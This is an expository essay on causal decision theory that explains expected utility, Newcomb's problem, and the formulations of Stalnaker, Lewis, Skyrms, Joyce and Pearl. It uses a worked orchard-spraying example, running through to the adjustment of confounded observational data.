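# Predicted consequences and observed outcomes in causal decision theory

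## The theory and the question about observation

Causal decision theory holds that a rational agent should choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best, given the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Outcomes that the act merely indicates, without causing them, do not count. A few philosophers, including Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, developed the theory during the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about two boxes of money.

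An agent applies causal decision theory before acting, so every consequence it weighs is a prediction. This raises the question of whether the agent can choose well without ever having observed an outcome, or whether its predictions are worthless until it has observed many.

### Acts, states, outcomes and expected utility

An act is an option the agent can carry out at will at the time of choice. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the act turns out. An outcome is everything the agent cares about that results from an act in a given state, whether or not the agent ever sees it. Thoma notes that since Leonard Savage's 1954 work, decision theorists have usually set these out in a table, with acts in the rows and states in the columns.

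Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone going out who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The day will be either rainy or dry.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0 | −1 |
| Leave it | −10 | 0 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good a fully specified outcome is for the agent and need not track money. Titelbaum imagines a person with no money on a cold night, waiting for a bus that costs exactly $1. A stranger offers either a dollar or a coin flip that pays $2.02 or nothing. The flip has the higher average payout ($1.01), but the first dollar gets the person home and the second adds very little, so taking the sure dollar makes sense. If one dollar is worth 100 units of utility and $2.02 is worth 102, the flip has an expected utility of only 51.

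The agent also has credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose the person with the umbrella has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the agent's credence in the corresponding state. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.7 = −0.7, and leaving it has an expected utility of −10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = −3, so the person should take the umbrella.

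No cell of the table contains −0.7. An expectation is an average over possibilities, not a forecast of what the agent will see. Similarly, a fan can rationally expect 2.2 hits from a batter who will certainly not make 2.2 hits tonight. The person who takes the umbrella will get 0 or −1, and neither result would show that −0.7 was a miscalculation.

### Why the probabilities must depend on the act

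In the umbrella case, carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The same method goes wrong when the act can influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study.

His argument is that not studying dominates studying. One act dominates another when it has the better outcome in every state, and choosing the dominant act usually seems sensible. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, assigns a utility of 1 to passing after study, 5 to passing without study, −8 to failing after study and −2 to failing without it. Not studying is therefore better whether he passes or fails, so it has the higher expected utility for any fixed credence in passing.

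The mistake is to use the same credence in passing for both rows, even though studying makes passing more likely. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if he studies and 20% confident if he does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + (−8) × 0.1 = 0.1, and not studying has 5 × 0.2 + (−2) × 0.8 = −0.6, so he should study.

This repair leaves open what "the probability of passing if he studies" means, and the two main schools of decision theory interpret it differently. In a 1965 book, Richard Jeffrey read it as an ordinary conditional probability, the credence the student would have in passing on learning that he had studied. An average calculated this way is the news value of the act. Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should choose the act with the highest news value. Titelbaum points out that Jeffrey's formula applies equally well to things the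 agent can't control. For example, a fan can use it to work out whether it would be good news that an injured player is on the field tonight.

Causal decision theorists object that one event can be evidence for another without influencing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, you have some reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Causal decision theorists therefore ask how likely a state would be if the agent were to perform the act, counting only what the act itself would change. The student's case comes out the same on both theories, because studying is evidence of passing by virtue of helping to cause it. The two theories agree in most everyday choices for the same reason.

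### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which they disagree is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

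| | Being predicted one-boxing | Being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the agent is 99% confident that the prediction is right, one-boxing would be very good news, because it would almost certainly mean that the million is there. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, Titelbaum calculates the news value of one-boxing as 990,000 and that of two-boxing as 11,000. An evidential decision theorist who accepts these credences therefore takes one box.

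In the causal calculation, the being has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. Both rows therefore use the same credence *p* that the million is there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth exactly 1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the being's accuracy does not affect the comparison. The dominance reasoning that misled the student is sound here because the states are causally independent of the acts.

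*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives a second argument for the same answer, in which a friend who helped to fill the boxes has agreed to signal which choice is better. The friend will signal "take both" whether the opaque box is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing, or full, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows what the signal will be without looking at it, and could follow the advice even if the friend did not exist. In this case, at least, looking inside the box would not change which act a causal decision theorist should choose.

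Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, described the evidential recommendation as "an irrational policy of managing the news". The complaint is stronger in more familiar cases. Yudkowsky, in *Causal decision theories*, supposes that a parasite makes people fonder of petting cats, and that in an experiment 20% of those who pet a kitten carry the parasite, against 10% of those who do not. The kitten is certified free of the parasite. Petting it is therefore a symptomatic act, which means it is evidence for a state that it does not cause. An evidential agent who goes by these figures does not pet the kitten. A causal agent pets it, reasoning that doing so cannot affect whether it already has the parasite.

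Philosophers have not settled the matter. Some think that two-boxing loses its appeal if the being is certain to be right, because the choice then seems to be between a million dollars and a thousand. Causal decision theorists reply that a one-boxer who receives $1,000,000 would still have received $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Evidential decision theorists can add that conditional probability has an exact definition, whereas causation is notoriously murky, and that one-boxers nearly always end up richer. Titelbaum reports a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of the philosophers polled favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one. According to the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, the figures in a similar 2020 survey were 39.0% and 31.2%.

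Philosophers also disagree about what to call the theory, though the agent's task is to predict outcomes whatever the name. Brian Hedden has proposed "counterfactual decision theory", because the guiding idea, as he sees it, is to choose options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the theory's founders meant this all along, and cites James Joyce, a later defender of the theory, who says that evaluating an act means asking "what would happen were it to be done".

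### What "needing observed outcomes" could mean

An observed outcome is a result the agent has learned of, from its own act or someone else's. A predicted consequence is what the agent believes, with some probability, an act would bring about. Someone who asks whether causal decision theory needs observed outcomes or only predicted consequences could have any of three demands in mind.

One possible requirement is that the agent see the result of this very act before choosing it. Ordinarily nobody can, because the result does not exist until the agent acts. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, begin instead with propositions of the form "If I were to do *a*, then *c* would happen", which a person can believe, fully or partly, without observing *c*. The exceptions, in which an agent does see the result beforehand, involve foreknowledge, which *Decision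 and foreknowledge* defines as knowledge of a future event that is caused by the event itself. An agent with a trustworthy crystal ball would have foreknowledge, and philosophers dispute whether causal decision theory can handle such cases.

The demand may instead be for a track record of how similar acts turned out. The student's 90% and 20% presumably come from earlier exams, classmates' results or something similar. Even in Newcomb's problem, Nozick has the agent know that the being has often predicted people's choices correctly. Theorists tend to say little about where such probabilities come from, and Yudkowsky remarks that many academic discussions treat the probabilities of what an act would cause as "heaven-sent". A track record also has to be interpreted. The kitten figures are observed outcomes of a sort, but a causal agent would draw the opposite conclusion from the same 10% and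 20% if it thought that kittens passed the parasite on.

Finally, a choice can be right even if it turns out badly, so the agent doesn't have to check the result afterwards. Suppose the person with the umbrella carries it all day under a clear sky. Leaving it at home would have been better by one unit. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes what an agent ought to do in light of all the facts from what it ought to do in light of its beliefs, and expected utility is a guide to the latter. With a credence of 0.3 in rain, taking the umbrella was the right choice. Even careful checking can't show the agent what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Skyrms (1998), in *Bayesian subjunctive conditionals for games and decisions*, notes that an agent who has done A may think, "If I had done B, the outcome would have been worse." The agent has to infer B's outcome, much as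 it had to predict A's.

Causal decision theory does not require an agent to see an act's result before choosing the act. Its rule for choosing does not refer to a record of similar acts either, though an agent with no such evidence will often predict badly. Checking the result afterwards cannot change whether the choice was rational, but it can improve the agent's beliefs for its next choice.

### The orchard

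We can work out these answers with one example, in which a grower decides whether to spray an orchard. Spraying costs 10, a saved crop is worth 100, and the grower cares about nothing else, so these amounts can be used as utilities. The grower does not know what spraying would do for the crop this year and considers three possibilities.

- K1: the crop survives only if the grower sprays (credence 0.4).
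- K2: the crop survives either way (credence 0.4).
- K3: the grower loses the crop either way (credence 0.2).

Each of these is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a complete statement of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. Spraying does not affect which of the three is true, and it affects the crop only if K1 is true.

| | K1 (0.4) | K2 (0.4) | K3 (0.2) |
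|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Do not spray | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A grower who used "the crop survives" and "the crop is lost" as the states would repeat the student's blunder. Not spraying yields 100 instead of 90 if the crop survives and 0 instead of −10 if it is lost, so spraying would seem pointless either way. The hypotheses K1 to K3 avoid this mistake because they specify how spraying would affect the crop. Spraying is better by 90 if K1 is true and worse by 10 if K2 or K3 is. Neither act dominates, so the choice depends on the grower's credences.

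## How the theory computes what an act would cause

The grower can now put these credences and utilities together. In Lewis's version of the theory, the causal expected utility of an act A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A & K)

The sum runs over the dependency hypotheses. P(K) is the agent's credence in hypothesis K, and u(A & K) is the utility of doing A if K is true. For the orchard, the formula gives:

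- U(spray) = 0.4 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
- U(do not spray) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 40

So the grower should spray. Spraying gains 90 under K1 and loses 10 otherwise, so the difference between the acts is 90 × P(K1) − 10 × (1 − P(K1)), or 100 × P(K1) − 10. Spraying is better whenever the grower's credence in K1 exceeds 0.1.

How the grower divides the remaining credence of 0.6 between K2 and K3 doesn't affect the choice. If it all went to K2, spraying would be worth 90 and the other act 60. If it all went to K3, they would be worth 30 and 0. Each act is worth 60 more in the K2 case, but spraying is ahead by 30 in both cases.

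Every number in the calculation is either a credence the grower has now or the utility of an outcome that may never happen, so no term represents what actually happens to the crop this year. The 90 measures how good it would be to have paid for the spray and kept the crop, and the grower can set that figure without ever having sprayed. The 0.4 may well be based on past harvests, but the formula would give the same result if the grower had guessed it.

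Other causal decision theorists have written the formula differently. Their versions give the same result for the orchard example, and most of the differences between them arose from cases that an earlier version could not handle.

### Conditionals about what would happen

Stalnaker proposed the earliest version in a 1972 letter to Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper then elaborated it and made it public. It uses conditionals such as "if I were to spray, the crop would survive". If A > S stands for "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", the formula is

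U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A & S)

The causal formula uses P(A > S) where the evidential formula uses the conditional probability P(S | A). *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Germany's failed attempts to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War. If we ask what would have happened had Germany succeeded in 1944, we will probably conclude that Hitler would have used the weapons. If we suppose instead that Germany did in fact succeed, we still know that he never used any, so we infer that something, perhaps sabotage, stopped him. A causal decision theorist reasons about acts in the first way, by asking what would happen if they were performed.

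In the orchard, a sprayed crop would survive if K1 or K2 is true, so the grower has a credence of 0.8 that the crop would survive if sprayed. An unsprayed crop would survive only if K2 is true, and the grower's credence in K2 is 0.4. Spraying is therefore worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not spraying is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40, as before. This calculation uses "the crop survives" and "the crop is lost" as its states. They would mislead a grower who gave them the same credence for both acts, but here the credence in survival varies with the act.

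On Stalnaker's account, "if A were done, S would obtain" is true if S obtains in the nearest possible world in which someone does A. Which world counts as nearest depends on how we read the conditional. Gallow imagines someone who has taken both of Newcomb's boxes against a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. On one reading, if this person had one-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would have been there. On another, the prediction would have stayed the same and the person would have got nothing. Many of us can hear either as true. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the act and whatever the act influences. An agent therefore needs some view about what its acts influence before it can use the formula.

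The probability of the conditional also depends on when the agent evaluates it. Suppose that before choosing, the agent is 50% confident that the million is in the opaque box, and so 50% confident that it would get the million if it one-boxed. If it then learns that it has one-boxed, it becomes 99% confident both that the million is there and that the conditional is true, since once it has one-boxed, the conditional is true just when the million is there. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, calls this kind of merging of the two probabilities a collapse. She argues that, on assumptions which both causal theorists and their critics accept, the probability of a state given an act must equal the probability that the act would result in that state. If she is right, a causal theorist who relies on conditionals has to give up one of those assumptions.

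### Acts with chancy results

Stalnaker's formula also assumes that there is always a fact about what an act would lead to. Suppose nobody tosses a particular coin. Lewis thought that "if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all the sufficiently near worlds where someone tosses it. Presumably it lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false.

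Gallow gives an example in which this calculation goes badly wrong. Suppose I charge you $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If you take the bet, you will lose either $99 or $100. But suppose you know it is false that you would lose $99 if you took the bet, and also false that you would lose $100. Then you have zero credence in each conditional, so both terms in the sum are zero. The bet's expected utility is therefore 0, which makes it no worse than declining.

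Lewis avoided this by putting chances into the dependency hypotheses. You can be sure that if you took the bet, you would have a 50% chance of losing $99 and a 50% chance of losing $100, even if there is no fact about how the coin would land. The bet is then worth −99.5, counting each dollar as one unit of utility.

Skyrms arrived at nearly the same place by a different route. He found ordinary conditionals ambiguous and wanted to do without them where he could. So he separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from the factors the agent may influence, C:

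U(A) = Σ P(K) · [Σ P(C | K & A) · u(C & K & A)]

The inner sum, in brackets, runs over the C factors and gives the average utility of the act for one fixed setting of the things the agent can't influence. The outer sum averages these results over the possible settings.

In the orchard, the factors outside the grower's influence might be a fungus, which kills only unsprayed crops, and a late frost, which kills any crop. K1 is then true if there is fungus but no frost, K2 if there is neither, and K3 if there is frost. Suppose the spray fails to save the crop one time in ten when K1 is true. Spraying then has an average utility of 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80 when K1 is true, down from 90, and its overall expected utility falls from 70 to 66. The grower still ought to spray, and the calculation does not require settling whether the spray would save this particular crop if K1 were true.

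Skyrms's method can divide the possibilities more finely than Lewis's. For example, fungus with frost and frost alone are different settings of the factors, though they have the same result for the grower. Gallow proves that this finer division leaves the expected utilities unchanged if each cell of the partition, together with an act, fixes the chances of the outcomes, and if the agent's credences match those chances. An agent with advance news of the outcome might not meet the second condition.

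### Why the partition needs care

A partition is a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. Lewis's formula multiplies each utility by P(K), the probability of a possibility K in the partition. It uses the same P(K) for every act, which is legitimate only if the act does not influence which K is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy redescribes Newcomb's problem with "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as the states, and the act does influence which of these is true.

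| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Everything in this table is true, but an agent would misuse it by putting a fixed credence of 0.99 in the prediction's being right and multiplying as Lewis does. One-boxing would come out at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, which are the evidential figures. This is a mistake because the agent's act influences whether the prediction is right. If the being has predicted one-boxing, the agent would make the prediction right by one-boxing and wrong by two-boxing.

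Stalnaker's formula gives the causal answer even with this table. The conditional "if the agent one-boxed, the prediction would be right" is true exactly when the being predicted one-boxing, which is also when the million is there. The conditional therefore gets the same credence *p* as the million's being there. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing is again worth 1,000 more.

A partition can also be too coarse. Suppose the grower is as likely to spray as not and has tended to spray in the years when the crop needed it, but has noticed no sign that would explain the pattern. The grower might then have these credences in the combinations of act and hypothesis.

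| | K1 | K2 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Do not spray | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

The columns still add up to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so Lewis's formula still gives 70 and 40. But not spraying is now a symptomatic act, because it indicates that the crop doesn't need the spray.

If the grower merged K1 and K2 into a single state, "the crop can be saved", that state would have a credence of 0.8. Given that the crop can be saved and the grower doesn't spray, K2 is nine times as likely as K1, so not spraying has an average utility of 90 in this state. Its expected utility would become 0.8 × 90 = 72, while spraying would still be worth 70, so the grower would leave the crop alone. Not spraying comes out ahead because it is good news about the crop, even though it does nothing to help the crop. If the grower merged all three hypotheses, Lewis's formula would give the news value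 of each act.

Lewis's remedy was to allow only partitions of dependency hypotheses. Philosophers of causation face a similar difficulty when they try to define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects. Hitchcock points out in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision-theoretic Causation* that both kinds of theory eliminate spurious correlations by conditionalizing on "a carefully chosen partition".

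Others have tried to remove this restriction. Paul Weirich, for example, replaces the utility of "A and S" with the utility of the outcome that A would produce, given that S is in fact true. The grower then considers what would happen if a crop that can be saved were not sprayed, without treating the decision not to spray as further evidence. K1 and K2 are then equally likely, so not spraying has a utility of 50 in the coarse state and an expected utility of 0.8 × 50 = 40. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as important that expected utility not depend on the partition, since otherwise two accurate descriptions of the same problem could favour different acts.

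### Imaging

Even Lewis's chances may not always exist. Joyce imagines that you had one more child than you will ever actually have, and asks what the chance is that she would become a dentist. He thinks there is no answer, because the facts do not make any particular number reasonable.

Joyce and Howard Sobel therefore work with a method called imaging, which Lewis had introduced in the 1970s for other purposes. When an agent conditionalizes on an act, it discards every possible world in which it does something else and scales up the probabilities of those that remain. When it images on the act, it keeps all the probability, but moves each discarded world's share to nearby worlds in which it does perform the act. If P^A(W) is the probability that world W ends up with, the formula is

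U(A) = Σ P^A(W) · u(W)

To conditionalize on not spraying, the grower drops the top row of the table and doubles the bottom one, which gives 0.08 for K1, 0.72 for K2 and 0.20 for K3, and a news value of 72. To image on not spraying, the grower instead adds each number in the top row to the one below it, because the nearest world in which the grower doesn't spray has the same fungus and the same frost. The bottom row becomes 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and not spraying is worth 40.

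Gallow describes imaging as a generalization of Lewis's method, which itself generalizes Stalnaker's. All three give the same expected utilities if every act would have a definite outcome and outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. Otherwise they can disagree. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, argues from one such disagreement that Sobel's method is better than Lewis's. Lewis still conditionalizes on the act within each hypothesis, and Listwa thinks this treats the agent as a producer of evidence, much as evidential decision theory does. The merged states in the orchard are a simple example of this danger, though Lewis could fairly reply that his theory forbids them.

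### Interventions

A more recent version comes from the study of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. If some hidden state *s* influences both the act *a* and the outcome *e*, and the act influences the outcome too, the probabilities factor into

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

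The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the act. An intervention, written do(*a*), sets the act from outside, so this factor no longer applies. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, delete it and obtain

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) · P(s)

The agent then chooses the act that maximizes Σ P(e | do(a)) · u(e). An evidential agent would use P(s | a) instead of P(s), and so would treat the act as evidence about the hidden state. In the grower's table, the hidden state is whichever of K1, K2 and K3 is true. The probability that the crop survives is 0.72 given that the grower does not spray, but 0.4 given do(not spray) and 0.8 given do(spray). With the costs included, the expected utilities are again 40 for not spraying and 70 for spraying.

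Schwarz illustrates interventions with an experiment that pays some people to take a product that health-conscious people tend to take anyway. Because the paid group takes it for the money, their taking it is no evidence that they care more about their health than the control group does. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour brought the idea of an intervention into decision theory in 1994. According to Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, they concluded, among other things, that interventions are the right way to make sense of causal decision theory. Schwarz reports that they also suggested that everyone should use Jeffrey's formula and that the two schools don't really disagree about norms. On that view, what an agent should do would seem to depend largely on whether it regards its own act as an intervention.

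Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, stresses that do(*a*) is an instruction to change the graph and recalculate, not an event in the original probability space, so it isn't another proposition to conditionalize on. He gives an example where this difference matters even though no predictors or symptomatic acts are involved. A mechanism works when a part X is in the same position as another part U. Each position of U is about equally likely, and X nearly always follows U, so the mechanism nearly always works. If you force X into either position, it will match U only about half the time, so it is obviously better to leave the mechanism alone.

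This is easy to represent with interventions. Leaving the mechanism alone does not change the probability that it works, while forcing X either way lowers it. Vassend argues that evidential decision theory cannot accommodate both claims. We can see why if the agent has credences about what it will do. Its overall credence that the mechanism works must then be an average of its credences conditional on each act. If its credences conditional on forcing X are below that average, its credence conditional on leaving the mechanism alone must be above the average, not equal to it.

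Philosophers disagree about how much the choice of formula matters. Lewis thought the differences between causal decision theorists were small compared with what they had in common. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, thinks this understates the differences. Vassend notes that most philosophers seem to treat the versions as equivalent, though Pearl is less sure. The choice makes no difference in a case like the orchard, which has a definite list of hypotheses that the act can't influence.

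### Causing an outcome or making a difference to it

Hedden argues for renaming the theory "counterfactual decision theory", using cases in which an act causes a result but makes no difference to whether it happens. Suppose you want a window broken, and someone else's rock is already on its way to break it. If you throw your own rock, which takes some effort, it will knock the other one aside and break the window. Your throw would cause the window to break, but there is no point in throwing, and every existing version of causal decision theory implies the same. Hedden concludes that the theory does not really recommend doing what is likely to cause good results.

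Gallow replies that "cause" covers two relations. One holds between particular events, as when a throw breaks a window, and matters for deciding whom to blame. The other is influence, which concerns whether one thing depends on another. You have no influence over whether the window breaks, because it will break whether or not you throw. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory nearly always meant influence, despite some careless phrasing, and that influence is causal enough to justify the theory's name.

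Both sides can appeal to Hitchcock. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Hedden as following points Hitchcock made in 2013, but Gallow quotes Hitchcock as calling the dependence the theory relies on "a genuine causal relation in its own right".

The orchard example supports Gallow's substantive claim. Suppose K2 is true because a neighbour will spray the grower's trees if the grower does not. The grower's own spraying would then cause the crop to survive, in the sense that matters for credit and blame, but it would still waste 10. The original table already gives the right utilities, 90 for spraying and 100 for not spraying.

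Hedden also worries that a causal theory would ignore the value of the act itself. Suppose you enjoy walking, and going for a walk won't affect whether you have cake or jello for dinner. The walk doesn't cause itself, so its value might seem not to count. Gallow answers that the theory assigns utilities to outcomes, which include the act. If a walk and cake are each worth 2, jello and staying at home are each worth 0, and cake and jello are equally likely, then walking has an expected utility of 3 and staying at home has 1. The cost of spraying enters the grower's calculation in the same way.

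In Hedden's remaining, harder case, you are almost certain that the laws of nature are deterministic. Let Q be the proposition that the laws and the initial state of the universe together entail that you will take bet A.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | win $1 | lose $10 |
| Bet B | win $10 | lose $1 |

Bet B looks better in both columns, but nobody can take it while Q is true. So anyone who takes bet B will lose $1, and anyone who takes bet A will almost certainly win $1. Hedden argues that Lewis has to treat Q as outside your control, which would favour bet B. Gallow denies that Q can be a dependency hypothesis, because Q may depend on which bet you take.

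The theory's recommendation then depends on what would have been different if you had chosen differently. Some philosophers think the distant past would have differed in microscopic ways. On their view, you control bet A's payout and should take that bet. Lewis thought instead that a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred just before your choice. On his view, it may be that bet A would win $1 or that it would lose $10, while bet B would lose $1 regardless. Stalnaker's formula then favours bet A only if your credence that it would win exceeds 9/11. So Gallow's reply removes Hedden's simple argument for bet B, but the right choice still depends on a disputed question about conditionals.

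### Inferring causal beliefs from preferences

Some decision theorists prefer to avoid causation because nobody has defined it in terms of observable phenomena. Credences and utilities can seem just as hard to observe, but representation theorems connect them to preferences, which an agent can reveal by choosing. Such a theorem shows that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, there is a probability function and a utility function on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One typical condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Jeffrey proved a representation theorem for evidential decision theory, and Brad Armendt proved one for causal decision theory in the 1980s. In 1999 Joyce proved a more general theorem that covers both theories, depending on how one interprets the probabilities.

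Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, show that preferences can reveal an agent's causal beliefs as well. Their agent ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if there is fungus, spray; otherwise do nothing". If the ranking satisfies their axioms, it is possible to construct three things from it:

- a causal model, which is a set of equations giving the value of each variable in terms of others
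- a probability for each setting of the background factors that the model takes as given
- a utility for each complete setting of all the variables.

The agent prefers one intervention to another exactly when its expected utility, calculated from these three, is higher.

The causal equations come from patterns of indifference. Suppose the grower can either spray, or spray and also guarantee by some separate means that the crop survives. If the grower is indifferent between the two when there is fungus and no frost, and considers that situation possible, we can infer that the grower believes spraying would be enough to save the crop. Another axiom, cancellation, applies to two equally long lists of actions, paired in order, that call for the same interventions the same number of times in every possible situation. If an agent finds the first list's action at least as good in every pair but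 the last, it must find the second list's action at least as good in the last pair.

Halpern and Piermont also work out when only one causal model fits the agent's preferences. In other cases, several models fit equally well, so an outsider cannot tell from the agent's choices which one it believes. Either way, to learn the grower's causal beliefs, an outsider has to observe choices among interventions but needs no record of how the crops turned out.

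It is less clear that the numbers constructed from preferences are the agent's real credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has a 40% credence in heads, based on past tosses of a coin, but is confused about bets and bets as if the figure were 60%. A representation theorem would assign this person a credence of 60%. Defining credences by such theorems therefore reduces the expected utility rule to a requirement that preferences fit together. The traditional rule is more demanding because it requires agents to act on what they actually believe.

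## What evidence the predictions rest on

The grower's credence of 0.4 in K1 has so far been a stipulation. Evidence for such a credence can come from experiments, records of what other people did, knowledge of how sprays and pests work, expert advice, or comparison with similar products. Nearly all of this evidence ultimately comes from outcomes that somebody observed, but these need not include the outcome of the act the grower is considering, which may be something nobody has ever done.

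### Experiments and similar cases

The most direct evidence comes from trying the act on similar cases. In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), the statistician Philip Dawid gives the example of someone with a headache who is wondering whether to take two aspirins. On his account, this person needs one probability distribution for how long the headache would last with the aspirins and another for how long it would last without them. To estimate these, the person could give aspirin to a large group of people with similar headaches and withhold it from another such group.

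Dawid explains "similar" in terms of exchangeability. People are exchangeable for you if reordering them wouldn't change your credences about their results. You have to regard the people who took aspirin as exchangeable with one another, and with yourself if you were to take it. You also have to regard the people who didn't take it as exchangeable with one another, and with yourself if you were not to take it. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti then lets you treat the results within each group as independent draws from an unknown distribution for that group, which you can estimate and apply to your own headache.

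Whether these judgments are reasonable depends on what you know. If evening headaches last longer than morning ones, and you know who had which, it isn't reasonable to treat everyone in the group as exchangeable. If your own headache is unusually severe, you can't simply apply the group's figures to yourself. Using data on your own past headaches instead might well give a different answer. Dawid concludes that there is no "objective" distribution for you to find. Even a very well-run trial may be a poor guide for people unlike its participants. If a trial admitted only men aged 25 to 49 with mild headaches, a 20-year-old woman with a severe one has to decide how far its results apply to her.

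### A case of confounding

Often nobody has run an experiment, and the only records are of choices people made for their own reasons. Suppose the grower obtains last year's records for 100 orchards, 50 of which had a pest.

| | Orchards | Surviving crops |
|---|---|---|
| Infested, sprayed | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Infested, unsprayed | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Clean, sprayed | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| Clean, unsprayed | 40 | 36 (90%) |

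Altogether, 33 of the 50 sprayed crops survived (66%), compared with 38 of the 50 unsprayed ones (76%). Spraying still costs 10 and a crop is worth 100, so a grower who relied on these totals would value spraying at 56 and not spraying at 76.

The totals are misleading because people mostly sprayed where they had pests. Of the sprayed orchards, 80% were infested, compared with 20% of the unsprayed ones. Infestation is a confounder, meaning it influences both the act and the outcome. Among infested orchards, the sprayed ones did much better, and among uninfested orchards spraying made no difference.

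To estimate what spraying would do, the grower should work out the survival rates separately for infested and clean orchards, then average them with equal weight, because half of all orchards were infested.

- P(survives | do(spray)) = 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.75
- P(survives | do(not spray)) = 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.55

On these figures, spraying is worth 65 and not spraying is worth 55, so the grower should spray. This assumes the grower doesn't know whether the orchard has the pest. A grower who has found the pest should value spraying at 50 and not spraying at 20. A grower who is sure the orchard is clean should not spray, since spraying is then worth 80 and not spraying is worth 90.

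An experiment could have produced the same estimates without anyone recording which orchards had the pest. If people had tossed a coin to decide which orchards to spray, we would expect about half of each group to be infested, giving expected survival rates of 75% and 55%.

### The assumptions behind the adjustment

The adjusted figures are only as good as several assumptions about the orchards, which Dawid states in more general terms.

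- Once we know whether an orchard was infested, its owner's decision to spray tells us nothing more about the crop's prospects. This would be false if, say, richer owners sprayed more and also irrigated more.
- Spraying did not influence whether an orchard was infested.
- Spraying works the same way whether an owner chooses it or someone else imposes it.
- Spraying one orchard does not affect the crop in another.
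- The grower's own orchard is like the others, including in how likely it is to be infested.

It also helps that some owners of infested orchards didn't spray and some owners of clean ones did. If either group had been missing, the grower would have had to guess one of the four survival rates.

Dawid calls the first assumption conditional ignorability and points out that nobody can test such an assumption with the records alone. We would need to know how the crops of owners who meant to spray would have fared unsprayed, but those owners did spray, so the records contain no such crops. The most convincing reason to assume ignorability is that a randomizing device, such as a coin, decided who got the treatment.

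Changing the second assumption can reverse the advice. Suppose the spray kills the insects that eat the pest, and that this is why so many of the sprayed orchards were infested. The records could be the same, but the totals would now be the better guide. Spraying would give the orchard an 80% chance of infestation, and the crop would survive with probability 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.66. Without spraying, the probability of survival would be 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.76. As with the kitten figures, the act that the records support depends on the direction of causation.

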